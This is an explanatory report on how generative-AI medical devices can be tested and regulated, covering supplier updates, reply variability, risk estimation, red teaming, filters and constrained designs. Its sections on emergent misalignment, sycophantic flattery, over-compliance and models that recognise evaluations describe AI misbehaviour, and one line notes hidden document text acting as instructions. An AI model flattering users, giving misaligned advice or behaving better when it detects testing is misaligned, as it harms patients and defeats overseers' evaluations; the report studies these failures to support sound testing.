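Suzuki tested a task closer to a decision, which was to assess whether public FDA documents on blood glucose meters met a particular requirement. For each of 70 prompts, the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent each prompt to 14 commercial services five times a day on two consecutive days in October 2026. The services offered seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and another company's cloud.

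Twelve of the 14 services changed their verdict on at least one prompt. The least stable service, GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure cloud, changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 prompts in a day. Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three possible answers within five runs on one day to a prompt about the requirement that a study should include at least two meters, with ten measurements per meter at each glucose level.

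Most of these services did not let users switch off random word choice, because eight rejected a temperature of zero and four ignored it. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five runs each day, but overnight one verdict changed through one route and two changed through the other, although the model's name stayed the same. A maker that tested for a single day would have concluded that the verdicts were stable.

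The experiment's five identical answers don't rule out a chance of up to 45% that the answer would change on any given run. The experiment tested document checking, which is a different task from advising patients. Suzuki also works for a company that sells the repeatable system described in the paper.

### Has the model changed, or only the reply?

Because replies ordinarily vary so much, one different reply is weak evidence that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to compare many replies at once. The tester sends about 25 prompts to the service, ten times each, and does the same with a trusted copy of the model. If no copy is available, the tester can use replies the service gave earlier.

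The tester then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the two sets come from the same model, a reply should match replies from the other set about as often as replies from its own. The test measures the difference as

distance = average match within set A + average match within set B − 2 × average match between A and B

If replies within each set match at 12 positions on average, but replies from different sets match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the tester can pool the replies, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

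In simulations, the test's median detection rate for reduced precision or a hidden watermark in the text was 77.4%. It nearly always detected a switch to a different model, but only about three times in four when the two models were closely related. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published parameters as the trusted copy, and each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave measurably different replies, and some of their replies differed more from the original model's than an entirely different model's would have.

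Another simulation suggests that suppliers cannot easily confine a change to one task. Gao and colleagues trained a model a little further on computer code, and the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. An update that a supplier makes for programmers may therefore also alter a device that advises patients.

A device maker could run this test every night, but a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if the supplier changed nothing. A real alarm would show that replies had changed, but not whether they had got worse. A night without an alarm would not prove that the model was the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method on companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the test.

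### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model flattered them excessively. OpenAI's own checks before release had either missed the change or not treated it as a reason to stop. The company had trained the model and could test it however it liked, while a device maker that rents a model has fewer ways to test it. Any device that used the updated model would have changed twice, at the release and at the withdrawal.

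Flattery from a model can harm patients even when every stated fact is correct. Gorijavolu and colleagues cite three experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which a single exchange with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right. A patient who keeps playing down a chest pain needs a device that disagrees. Simple factual questions tend to get stable answers, so a maker that rechecked its device only with those could easily have missed the change.

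### Fixing the version and asking for notice

The simplest protection is version pinning, a contract under which the supplier keeps serving the tested version. But the same version can give less consistent replies through one service than through another. When Suzuki used Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of zero with the same settings on both services, the full reply varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service but on only 2 through Amazon's. The contract would therefore also need to cover the service used to access the model, the numerical precision, the filters and any hidden instructions, and preferably the type of processor. Suppliers that move work between machines to save money may refuse some of these terms.

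Pinning can also prolong patients' exposure to a dangerous fault. If the supplier fixes the fault in a later version of the model, devices pinned to the earlier version still have it until their makers have tested the replacement.

Notice of an update gives the maker time to run that test, and a supplier might also promise such notice in a device master file. Notice works best if the old version stays available for long enough afterwards. But a supplier can describe only the changes it knows about. Device makers notified of the GPT-4o update would have known to look for a change in behaviour, but probably not to look for flattery.

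### Running the same test again

A maker can also rerun its premarket test cases on the device after every update, or every night in case the supplier changes the model without announcing it. In October 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether nightly testing would be enough to catch such unannounced changes by a cloud supplier.

Such a test can catch a large change in a common error. A device that gives wrong advice 2% of the time will make about ten errors in 500 test cases. If the maker investigates whenever there are 16 or more errors, chance alone will trigger an investigation less than 5% of the time. An update that doubles the error rate to 4% will trigger one about 85% of the time.

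A 500-case test can easily miss rare dangers. If an update raises the rate of a dangerous reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the test still has a 61% chance of showing no such reply. Repeating the test every night helps if the same message sometimes gets a safe reply and sometimes a dangerous one, but not if only messages outside the 500 get dangerous replies.

An average can also hide a change. If an update corrects 15 answers and spoils 15 others, the score stays the same, although the device now fails different patients. The maker should compare results case by case, and needs to know beforehand how many would differ without an update. For GPT-6 Luna on Azure, two runs on the same day gave, on average, different verdicts on about ten of Suzuki's 70 prompts, so ten changed verdicts after an update would not show that the update caused them.

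Grading 500 replies at two minutes each would take clinicians nearly 17 hours a night, so a nightly test needs automatic grading. Innolitics proposes using a second language model as the grader, with engineers and radiologists checking a share of its decisions. If the device maker rents that model too, the grader's supplier can also change it, and a shift in the scores might come from either model.

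### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety, unless FDA has already approved that change in a predetermined change control plan. Innolitics compares such a plan to writing software to pass a set of tests that FDA has approved beforehand.

Such a plan for the brain scan software described earlier could name the change, the test and the pass mark. The table compares this plan with one for a device whose supplier replaces the model.

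| What the plan has to settle | The maker retrains its own scan software | The supplier replaces a rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| What will change | The software learns from scans by two more makes of scanner | Unknown when FDA approves the plan, and perhaps afterwards |
| What to test | The original 500 scans, plus scans from the new machines | The original cases, plus whatever else the update affected |
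| When patients get the new version | After it passes, for instance if the lower end of the sensitivity interval stays above 80% | On the supplier's date, unless a contract says otherwise |
| What happens if it fails | The maker keeps the old version | The old version may no longer be available |

The plan for the scan software works because the maker chooses the change and can cancel it. A contract could give the maker of a language-model device much of the same control. If the supplier agrees to keep the old version running unchanged for, say, six months after releasing a new one, the maker can test the new version and decide when to switch. The switch is then the maker's own change, which a plan can cover.

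Even then, retraining scan software on two more makes of scanner is a smaller change than replacing a foundation model. After the retraining, reviewers have good reason to look for problems in scans from those machines. A new foundation model may behave differently on any message, so the approval would depend almost entirely on the fixed test, which misses some inputs. FDA could reasonably allow this replacement for a tool that summarises consultations and refuse it for one that adjusts insulin doses.

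### What FDA asked about suppliers' updates

In Question 24 of its 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate updates to third-party models that may affect safety or effectiveness, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington adds that FDA named contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms.

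FDA is considering a range of controls for changes in general, from requiring the maker only to document a change in its own quality records to requiring FDA authorisation before the change is made. Prior authorisation makes little sense for an update that a supplier has already installed, unless the maker can go back to the old version or switch the device off.

FDA's quality rules have a related gap. Lenz notes that the rules require makers to verify a device again when they change its design, but that a generative device may change without any distinct modification. Lenz thinks change control plans could help and that FDA may also need to update the rules.

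Innolitics answers Question 24 by recommending pinned model versions, notice of changes and nightly tests. As a consultancy, it could profit from these services. It argues more broadly that FDA should accept less evidence before sale in return for this continuous checking. Gorijavolu and colleagues, who wrote about consumer chatbots and not in reply to FDA, want developers to provide stable version numbers and publish a record of changes to the model, its safety features and its personalisation. Such a record would help a device maker find out why a test result had changed, and would cost the developer less than keeping old versions running.

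RAPS reported that after FDA's November 2024 meeting, AdvaMed, which lobbies for device companies, considered the agency's existing powers before and after sale sufficient for generative devices, while the American College of Radiology said that FDA needed to update its routes to market. Under its existing powers, FDA can act on suppliers' updates mainly through the device maker. It could refuse a device whose maker has no right to notice of updates or to a fixed version, leaving the maker to get those terms from the supplier.

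## Can tests find behaviour that nobody anticipated?

Rerunning old test cases after an update shows whether the old results still hold, but little about failures nobody had in mind when choosing the cases. Device makers pick many cases from a list of things that could go wrong, and FDA's 2024 concern about "emergent or unanticipated behavior" refers to failures missing from that list.

### How makers decide what could go wrong

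Many device makers follow ISO 14971, an international standard titled *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

The maker first describes the intended use and any readily predictable misuse. It then lists hazards and the chains of events that could expose someone to them. For each one, it estimates the probability and severity of harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable under its own criteria. If not, it adds controls. The best control is to design the hazard out, followed by a protective measure such as an alarm, then a written warning. Finally, the maker checks that each control is in place and works.

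The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), an Indian edition of ISO's guide, gives the example of an insulated wire inside a device. The insulation has a 1% chance of cracking. It then has a 10% chance of falling off, and there is a 10% chance that the user switches the device on and a 10% chance that the user opens the cover. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone is exposed to a live wire. If one exposure in 1,000 is fatal, the probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

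A maker could apply the same arithmetic to a chatbot. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from someone with bleeding in the brain, the chatbot wrongly reassures one in 50 of these people, and one in four of those it reassures is seriously harmed by waiting. The probability of serious harm is then 1 in 2 million per message. A sample scale in the guide labels anything below 1 in a million "improbable". Yet if the chatbot received 20 million messages a year, it would seriously harm about ten people a year. The guide lets makers count risk per use, per device or across a population, and how serious the risk of a widely used chatbot looks can depend on which they choose.

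The least reliable number in this calculation is the 1 in 50. Insulation wears out at random, and engineers can measure how often. A software error, by contrast, is what the guide calls a systematic fault, which causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs and otherwise stays hidden. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, no agreed method exists for estimating how often such faults occur. A cautious maker can set the unknown probability to 1, which in this example raises the risk to 1 in 40,000. If the maker can't estimate the probability of harm at all, it should judge the risk by severity alone and focus on preventing the dangerous situation.

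All of this works only for hazards that someone has listed. ISO 14971 requires makers to trace each identified hazard through to its controls and checks, so a complete file proves only that the maker dealt with everything on its own list. FDA's guidance on software documentation asks makers to consider "known or foreseeable" hazards and excludes "purely hypothetical risks" when determining how much documentation a device needs. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable because nobody could list every imaginable hazard. According to the FDA minutes, the agency's advisers asked in 2024 for a device's known or potential failure modes and for tests of edge cases, but both requests depend on what the maker has thought of.

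Makers of generative devices also have less help with the list than makers of other AI devices. The guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning that ISO (2026) published in June 2026 excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary from a testing and certification body, calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because generative models meet the guide's own definition of machine learning. A chatbot maker could still borrow from the guide's table of hazards, which covers biased data and users who trust a device too much. But NSF notes that the guide assumes limited variation in inputs, a bounded set of outputs and a definable right answer.

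### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

Researchers use "emergent" in several senses, which do not all create the same problem for testers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised one sense, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose steeply. If abilities appear this way, tests of a small model give little warning of what a larger one will do.

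Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. A model that gets each part right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 70% per part it scores 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

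That explains many of the jumps, though perhaps not all. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their training had passed a certain point.

The dispute is mainly about forecasting the abilities of models that do not exist yet. A reviewer has a finished model and can measure any ability directly, provided somebody thinks to test for it. The argument about scoring is still useful to a device maker comparing two versions. If a discharge letter needs ten correct facts, a small change in the reliability of each fact can cause a large rise or fall in the share of perfect letters.

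### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning, which a device maker may do itself, can cause a stranger kind of emergence. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

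Bad medical advice can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set, then asked them 44 questions designed to draw out malicious or illegal suggestions.

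Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. When asked for ways to make money fast, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance proposed robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a reviewer checking the training data is more likely to miss them. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models by rewarding wrong answers instead of supplying them.

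The size of the effect varies widely. Turner and colleagues (2025) built training sets from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and reported misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models whose training data was half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Five of them, including both models trained on bad medical advice, showed almost no broad misalignment. The sixth, trained on financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, plus or minus 8 points.

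No sensible device maker would train a model only on wrong advice, but some wrong answers may slip in, as errors did in the early MeditronFO training data. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of wrong answers. When they used human-written text, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Training on about 200 harmless examples also reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. The danger to a careful maker is therefore probably much smaller than the headline experiments suggest, but they do show that a maker who fine-tunes a model on medical text should also test it on other subjects, since a patient using a therapy chatbot may well mention needing money.

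Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. Of 2.1 million internal features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens a villainous character that the model had already learned from its original training text.

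Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

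Other researchers put more weight on the intent that the training data implies, or on the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the explanations rest on different models and data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the spread of bad behaviour is surprising, given how the original model already represented the training examples.

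The effect is also hard to capture in a single percentage, because the rate changes with the questions, the model that does the grading and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a test with 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy, and ran it on eight models and 13 training sets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which models passed standard tests after attempts to fix the problem, but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues.

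### Failures that need a long conversation

A device can answer individual messages well and still go wrong over a long exchange. Gorijavolu and colleagues suggest testing with, for example, a parent who wants approval for refusing a vaccine. The device's first reply may be excellent, but the test should check whether it still disagrees with the parent by the tenth.

Suppose that each time a user insists on something false, the device has a 3% chance of agreeing. A test with one round of insistence will show a 3% failure rate. Over 20 rounds, the chance that the device agrees at least once is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. This calculation treats the rounds as independent, but the model generates each reply from the whole conversation, so agreeing once may make it more likely to agree again.

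Laban and colleagues measured a related loss in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and had a simulated user give the same instruction piece by piece. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by 39% on average. Most of the loss came from the models becoming less reliable, so a good result in one conversation was a weaker guide to the next. The tasks were not medical, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

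A model can also agree to something illogical at once. Danielle Bitterman, a cancer doctor and researcher, told FDA's advisers in 2024 that the tuning that teaches models to follow instructions can make them overly compliant, according to the FDA minutes. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), her team tested five models with requests that made no sense, such as telling people to avoid a brand-name drug and take its generic equivalent, although the two are the same medicine. The models complied with up to 100% of the requests even though they could match the names correctly, so a test of drug names would have missed the problem. Inviting them to refuse and reminding them to recall the facts first helped considerably.

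This matters most for devices that people use for months. In its 2025 briefing on mental health devices, FDA noted that patients might become more symptomatic while using one, and asked its advisers which features could increase the risks of long-term use. It also said that the length of a clinical trial should suit the course of the disorder and the expected length of treatment. For a chatbot that treats depression, testing separate messages, or even separate ten-minute conversations, would miss how most patients will use it. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users shows that even a large developer can release such a fault.

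### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these tests assume that a device behaves the same way in a test as it does with a patient. Needham, Edkins and colleagues examined part of that assumption in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Given a random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

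Those models were answering a direct question, but models sometimes bring up the subject themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which Gorijavolu and colleagues cite, reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. The model may have noticed it was being tested more often than that, since it could do so without writing anything about it.

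None of this evidence comes from a medical device. Gorijavolu and colleagues raised the possibility for consumer health chatbots but did not measure it. Recognising a test also does not necessarily change a model's answer. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will probably get it wrong in a test too. The greater worry is behaviour the model can vary, such as whether it contradicts a user or keeps urging someone to call a crisis line.

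If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results can greatly understate its failure rate. A model that gives a dangerous reply to 1% of real messages, but recognises 60% of the test cases and answers all of those safely, will show a failure rate of 0.4%. Testing more cases won't correct the error. If the model recognises every case, a clean record of any length is no evidence of how it treats patients.

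A maker can reduce the risk that a model recognises a test by writing cases that look less like exam questions. An opening such as "A 45-year-old man presents with" is an obvious clue. After a small pilot, the maker could mix real messages with test messages and ask the model to sort them, much as Needham and colleagues did. If the model does no better than chance, test recognition is a less likely explanation for good results, but it remains possible because a model may respond to clues that it does not report when asked.

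### Searching for failures that are not on the list

In red teaming, people try to make a system fail. They can adapt as they go, so they may find a fault that no one had listed in advance. Chang, Farah and colleagues reported one such exercise in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025). Eighty clinicians, students and technical staff wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations, and the researchers collected replies from four versions of ChatGPT. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 replies inappropriate because of problems with safety, privacy, accuracy or bias.

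That yield shows that a few hundred prompts from people with varied expertise can turn up several hundred bad replies. It is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in practice, because the participants were looking for failures and the models are now old. Newer versions also introduced mistakes. Of the replies that were appropriate from GPT-3.5, 21.5% became inappropriate in later versions.

Red teams are expensive, so developers also automate the search. One model writes thousands of prompts, the device answers them, and another model grades the answers. The program then writes more prompts like the ones that caused failures. This covers far more inputs than 80 people can, but the grader mostly finds what its instructions describe. Domingues and colleagues gave their graders separate scoring instructions for each of the eight behaviours and state that the eight do not cover every form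 of misalignment. To find other behaviours, developers need people to read some of the replies that the grader passed.

Simulated patients extend the search to long conversations. By default they tend to be more cooperative than real patients, so a maker would have to instruct some of them to be stubborn, forgetful or inconsistent. Like automated graders, they are also limited by their instructions, because whoever writes the instructions decides which difficult patients the test includes.

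A maker with access to the model's parameters can look for warning signs inside the model. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, activity in the toxic persona feature distinguished the misaligned models from the others, and it sometimes rose before the models' answers showed any misalignment. Testers using this method don't have to guess which question will trigger the bad behaviour. So far, researchers have shown that it works only for one kind of fault, which they had produced on purpose, and a maker that rents its model usually can't use the method.

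### Estimating what the search has missed

However a maker searches, it has to decide when to stop. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, can help. It uses the failures a test has found to estimate how often new kinds will appear:

chance that the next case shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / cases tested

Suppose a maker tests 2,000 conversations, sorts the failures into types and finds 14 types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation will show a type of failure not seen in the test is 14/2,000, or about 0.7%. At that rate, about 7,000 of the next million conversations would show such a failure.

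This works because the next conversation, if it comes from the same source, should resemble those already in the set. Of those 2,000 conversations, 14 contain a type of failure that is absent from the other 1,999. These are the conversations with the types seen once.

The estimate has a margin of error, which also depends on how many types occurred twice. If there were five of those, an approximate 95% interval is

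0.7% ± 1.96 × √(14 + 2 × 5) / 2,000

or 0.2% to 1.2%. The same counts can show whether more testing is worthwhile. By a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956, the number of new types to expect from another 2,000 conversations is the number seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. With 14, 5, 2 and 1 types seen one, two, three and four times, the formula gives 14 − 5 + 2 − 1, or ten new types. A maker facing that forecast should keep testing.

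Like the rule of three, the method assumes independent and representative cases, correct grading and an unchanged model. Red-team conversations are not representative of real use, so for them the formula estimates only how likely the team's next attempt is to find something new. That estimate still helps the team decide when to stop.

The estimate also depends on how the maker sorts failures. Suppose "wrong dose for a child" and "wrong dose for an adult" were each seen once. If the maker counts them as a single type seen twice, the number of types seen once falls from 14 to 12 and the estimate drops to 0.6%. The maker should therefore set its sorting rules before the test, as far as it can for failures it has not yet seen.

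Finally, the formula gives the same weight to a misspelt drug name as to encouragement of suicide. A maker can apply it to dangerous failures alone. If two of the 14 types were dangerous, the estimate is that 0.1% of conversations, or about 1,000 in a million, would contain a new type of dangerous failure. Because this estimate is based on only two types, the true figure could easily be less than half or more than double.

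## Can a device be narrowed until it can be tested?

Many failures that testers miss begin with a request the maker never intended the device to handle. A maker can avoid some of them by accepting fewer kinds of input or allowing fewer kinds of answer. In its 2024 briefing, FDA suggested careful prompting, quality control of inputs and outputs, and foundation models limited to one topic, because existing numerical tests might still work on such devices. Innolitics similarly advised makers that year to constrain a device so that users cannot use it like ChatGPT.

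FDA's imaginary herb and drug app is meant only to summarise reported interactions. Once it is generative, it may also recommend treatments or invent interactions. FDA wanted makers to consider whether generative AI is the right tool for such a product, since users only need access to known information. If a maker uses generative AI anyway, how much of the app it can test depends on what it constrains.

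### Menus instead of a text box

The maker could replace the text box with two menus. With 300 herbs and 2,000 drugs, there are 600,000 possible pairs, and a computer could run them all in a week at one per second. Clinicians who spent two minutes reviewing each answer would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Sampling also gets easier, because pharmacy records show how often people take each drug, so the maker can estimate before sale which pairs will come up most.

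Menus don't limit the model's answers. At an ordinary temperature setting, the model might summarise the same pair correctly 99 times and recommend another herb on the hundredth. The maker could remove that variation by freezing the model and making its replies repeatable, as Suzuki did with an open-weight model, so that each pair had exactly one answer. But once clinicians had checked all 600,000 answers, the maker could store them in a table, and the app would no longer need the model.

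A form can also collect better information than a text box. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out facts that mattered, and a form can require them. But it includes only the questions its designer thought of, and each question multiplies the number of possible inputs. Adding five age bands, pregnancy and kidney disease would turn 600,000 combinations into 12 million. A user whose herb is missing from the menu may also pick one with a similar name, and testing the menu entries would not reveal that mistake.

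### Telling the model to stay within its job

If the maker keeps the text box, the easiest constraint to add is a standing instruction to the model. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how well instructions restrained 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They used a boundary from US law, under which software that helps doctors make decisions can fall outside the definition of a device, but not if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment. Under FDA's guidance, software for emergencies also counted as a device, because a doctor in a hurry cannot check its reasoning.

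The researchers told each model that it was a support tool without FDA authorisation, that it must not replace or direct a professional's judgement, and that a specific directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency. They then asked about preventive care, followed by an emergency such as cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they pleaded, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". In a second round, they added 48 examples from FDA's guidance to the instructions. They ran each of five scenarios five times, so every figure in this table comes from 25 replies.

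| Request | Instructions | GPT-4 replies with device-like advice | Llama-3 replies with device-like advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | Rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea | Rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Every final reply on preventive care stayed within the rules. In four cases, however, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice before an apology replaced it. A separate filter seems to have removed advice that the instructions had not prevented.

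With only 25 replies, the margins of error are wide. The usual 95% interval for the 52% figure runs from about 32% to 72%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs repeated only five scenarios. The rise from 36% to 76% is weak evidence that the examples backfired, but there is little sign that they helped.

Replies that broke the rules could still help the patient. Several recommended ordinary first aid, such as naloxone for an opioid overdose, and a patient could die if a device withheld that advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for an opioid overdose.

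Newer models may follow such instructions better, and neither of the two models tested was part of a product built for the job. FDA also revised its guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026, according to Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, so reviewers might now classify some of the replies differently. A maker still has to measure how often its own model breaks the rule rather than assume that an instruction works, and that measurement has the same sampling problems as measuring any other failure.

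The difficulty also arises under EU law. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a specialised model's leftover general abilities conflict with the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a maker to define, estimate and reduce the risks of a device's stated purpose.

### A filter and its two kinds of error

A filter checks each message before the model answers and rejects those outside the device's purpose. Zhou recommends testing the filter separately from the model and the rest of the product. Zhou also treats out-of-scope advice as a separate risk category, even when the advice is technically correct.

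Testing a filter is much like testing the brain scan software. Each message should be either accepted or rejected, so the maker can count both kinds of error without reading the model's replies. But even low error rates produce many errors when an app receives many messages. Suppose it receives a million a year and 5% of them, or 50,000, are out of scope. A filter that stops 99% of these still lets 500 through. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of the other 950,000, it blocks 9,500 legitimate questions.

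Whether the maker should make the filter stricter depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 1% of the out-of-scope messages that get through receive a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 legitimate questions is urgent enough that refusing it causes harm. These rates and the strict filter's rates in this table are invented.

| Per million messages | No filter | Ordinary filter | Strict filter |
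|---|---|---|---|
| Share of out-of-scope messages stopped | 0% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Out-of-scope messages that get through | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Legitimate questions refused | 0 | 9,500 | 47,500 |
| People harmed by a reply | 500 | 5 | Fewer than 1 |
| People harmed by a refusal | 0 | About 10 | About 48 |

The ordinary filter prevents nearly all the harm. The strict filter spares four or five more people from a bad reply but harms 38 more by refusing them. If a maker reported only the share of out-of-scope messages stopped, the worse filter would look better. FDA's proposed benchmarks guard against this by also counting excessive refusal as a failure.

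The filter has to be tested on enough out-of-scope messages for the result to be informative. If 10 of 1,000 test messages get through, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.4% to 1.6%, so between 190 and 810 of the 50,000 messages could get through. The maker also has to guess which out-of-scope questions users will ask.

Some messages are neither clearly in scope nor clearly out of scope. A user of the herb app might type, "Can I take St John's wort with my tablets? They've stopped working and I can't go on like this." The first sentence is in scope, but the second may be a sign of suicidal thoughts, and a bare refusal would be a poor response. The filter therefore needs an option besides accepting and rejecting, such as sending the user to a crisis line. Long conversations are also hard to filter, because each message can look acceptable on its own while the conversation drifts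 from reported interactions to what the user should take.

### Answers drawn only from approved documents

The maker could instead restrict where the answers come from. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for the passages closest in meaning to the user's question. It adds these passages to the prompt and instructs the model to answer only from them.

Limiting a device to finding a passage and reporting what it says splits one hard test into two easier ones. For each test question, the maker knows which passage the search should find, so a computer can check the result. A grader can then compare the reply with the passage sentence by sentence, which takes less expertise than judging whether the reply is good medicine. If the search finds the right passage 97% of the time and the model reports it faithfully 98% of the time, about 95% of replies will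 faithfully report the right passage.

The collection can still lead to wrong answers. If it contains nothing about taking a particular herb with a particular drug, the app should answer that it found no report, but the model may say that the two are safe together. The model also retains everything it learned in training, and the only safeguard against its using that is an instruction. Zhou adds that updating the documents can change the answers even if nobody has touched the product's code, and that text hidden in a document can act as an instruction to the model.

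A stricter design lets the model choose sentences from approved documents but not write its own. An ordinary program can then check every reply, including after the device is sold, to confirm that each sentence appears word for word in an approved document. This check blocks invented interactions, but the model can still choose a sentence that answers the wrong question. For example, someone who asks about ginger might get a warning about ginseng. The maker can only estimate how often that happens, by testing a sample.

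### A fixed set of answers

The maker could also limit the app to four answers: "serious interaction", "minor interaction", "none reported" and "not in our sources". Before picking each token, the software would set to zero the probability of any token that does not continue one of these answers. Alternatively, a small program could discard any reply that is not on the list.

No message, however strange or hostile, can now make the app recommend a different herb. The maker can establish this by checking the program, without testing any messages. Of the methods so far, only this one and the word-for-word check completely rule out a kind of failure.

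Neither proves that the answer is right. The model might still output "none reported" for a dangerous pair, and a slight change in wording might change its answer. But each reply now has one correct value, so the maker can report sensitivity and specificity as it would for a scan. Once experts have agreed on the right answers, a computer can grade 30,000 cases in seconds.

Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers can cause errors. In the experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, some models chose the wrong letter for an asthma emergency that they handled correctly in free text. A fixed list also prevents the model from asking a question, such as how much of the herb the user takes. If the maker adds a box in which the model explains its choice, the explanation can include the treatment advice that the list was meant to exclude.

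### A protocol that makes the decision

The last method keeps the open conversation but takes the clinical decision away from the model. The clearest official example is UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA (2025) cleared it as K253281, less than three months after receiving the submission.

A clinician first sets up the treatment plan, which specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by keypad, chat or voice. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software has a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service, and computes the instructions from the clinician's settings.

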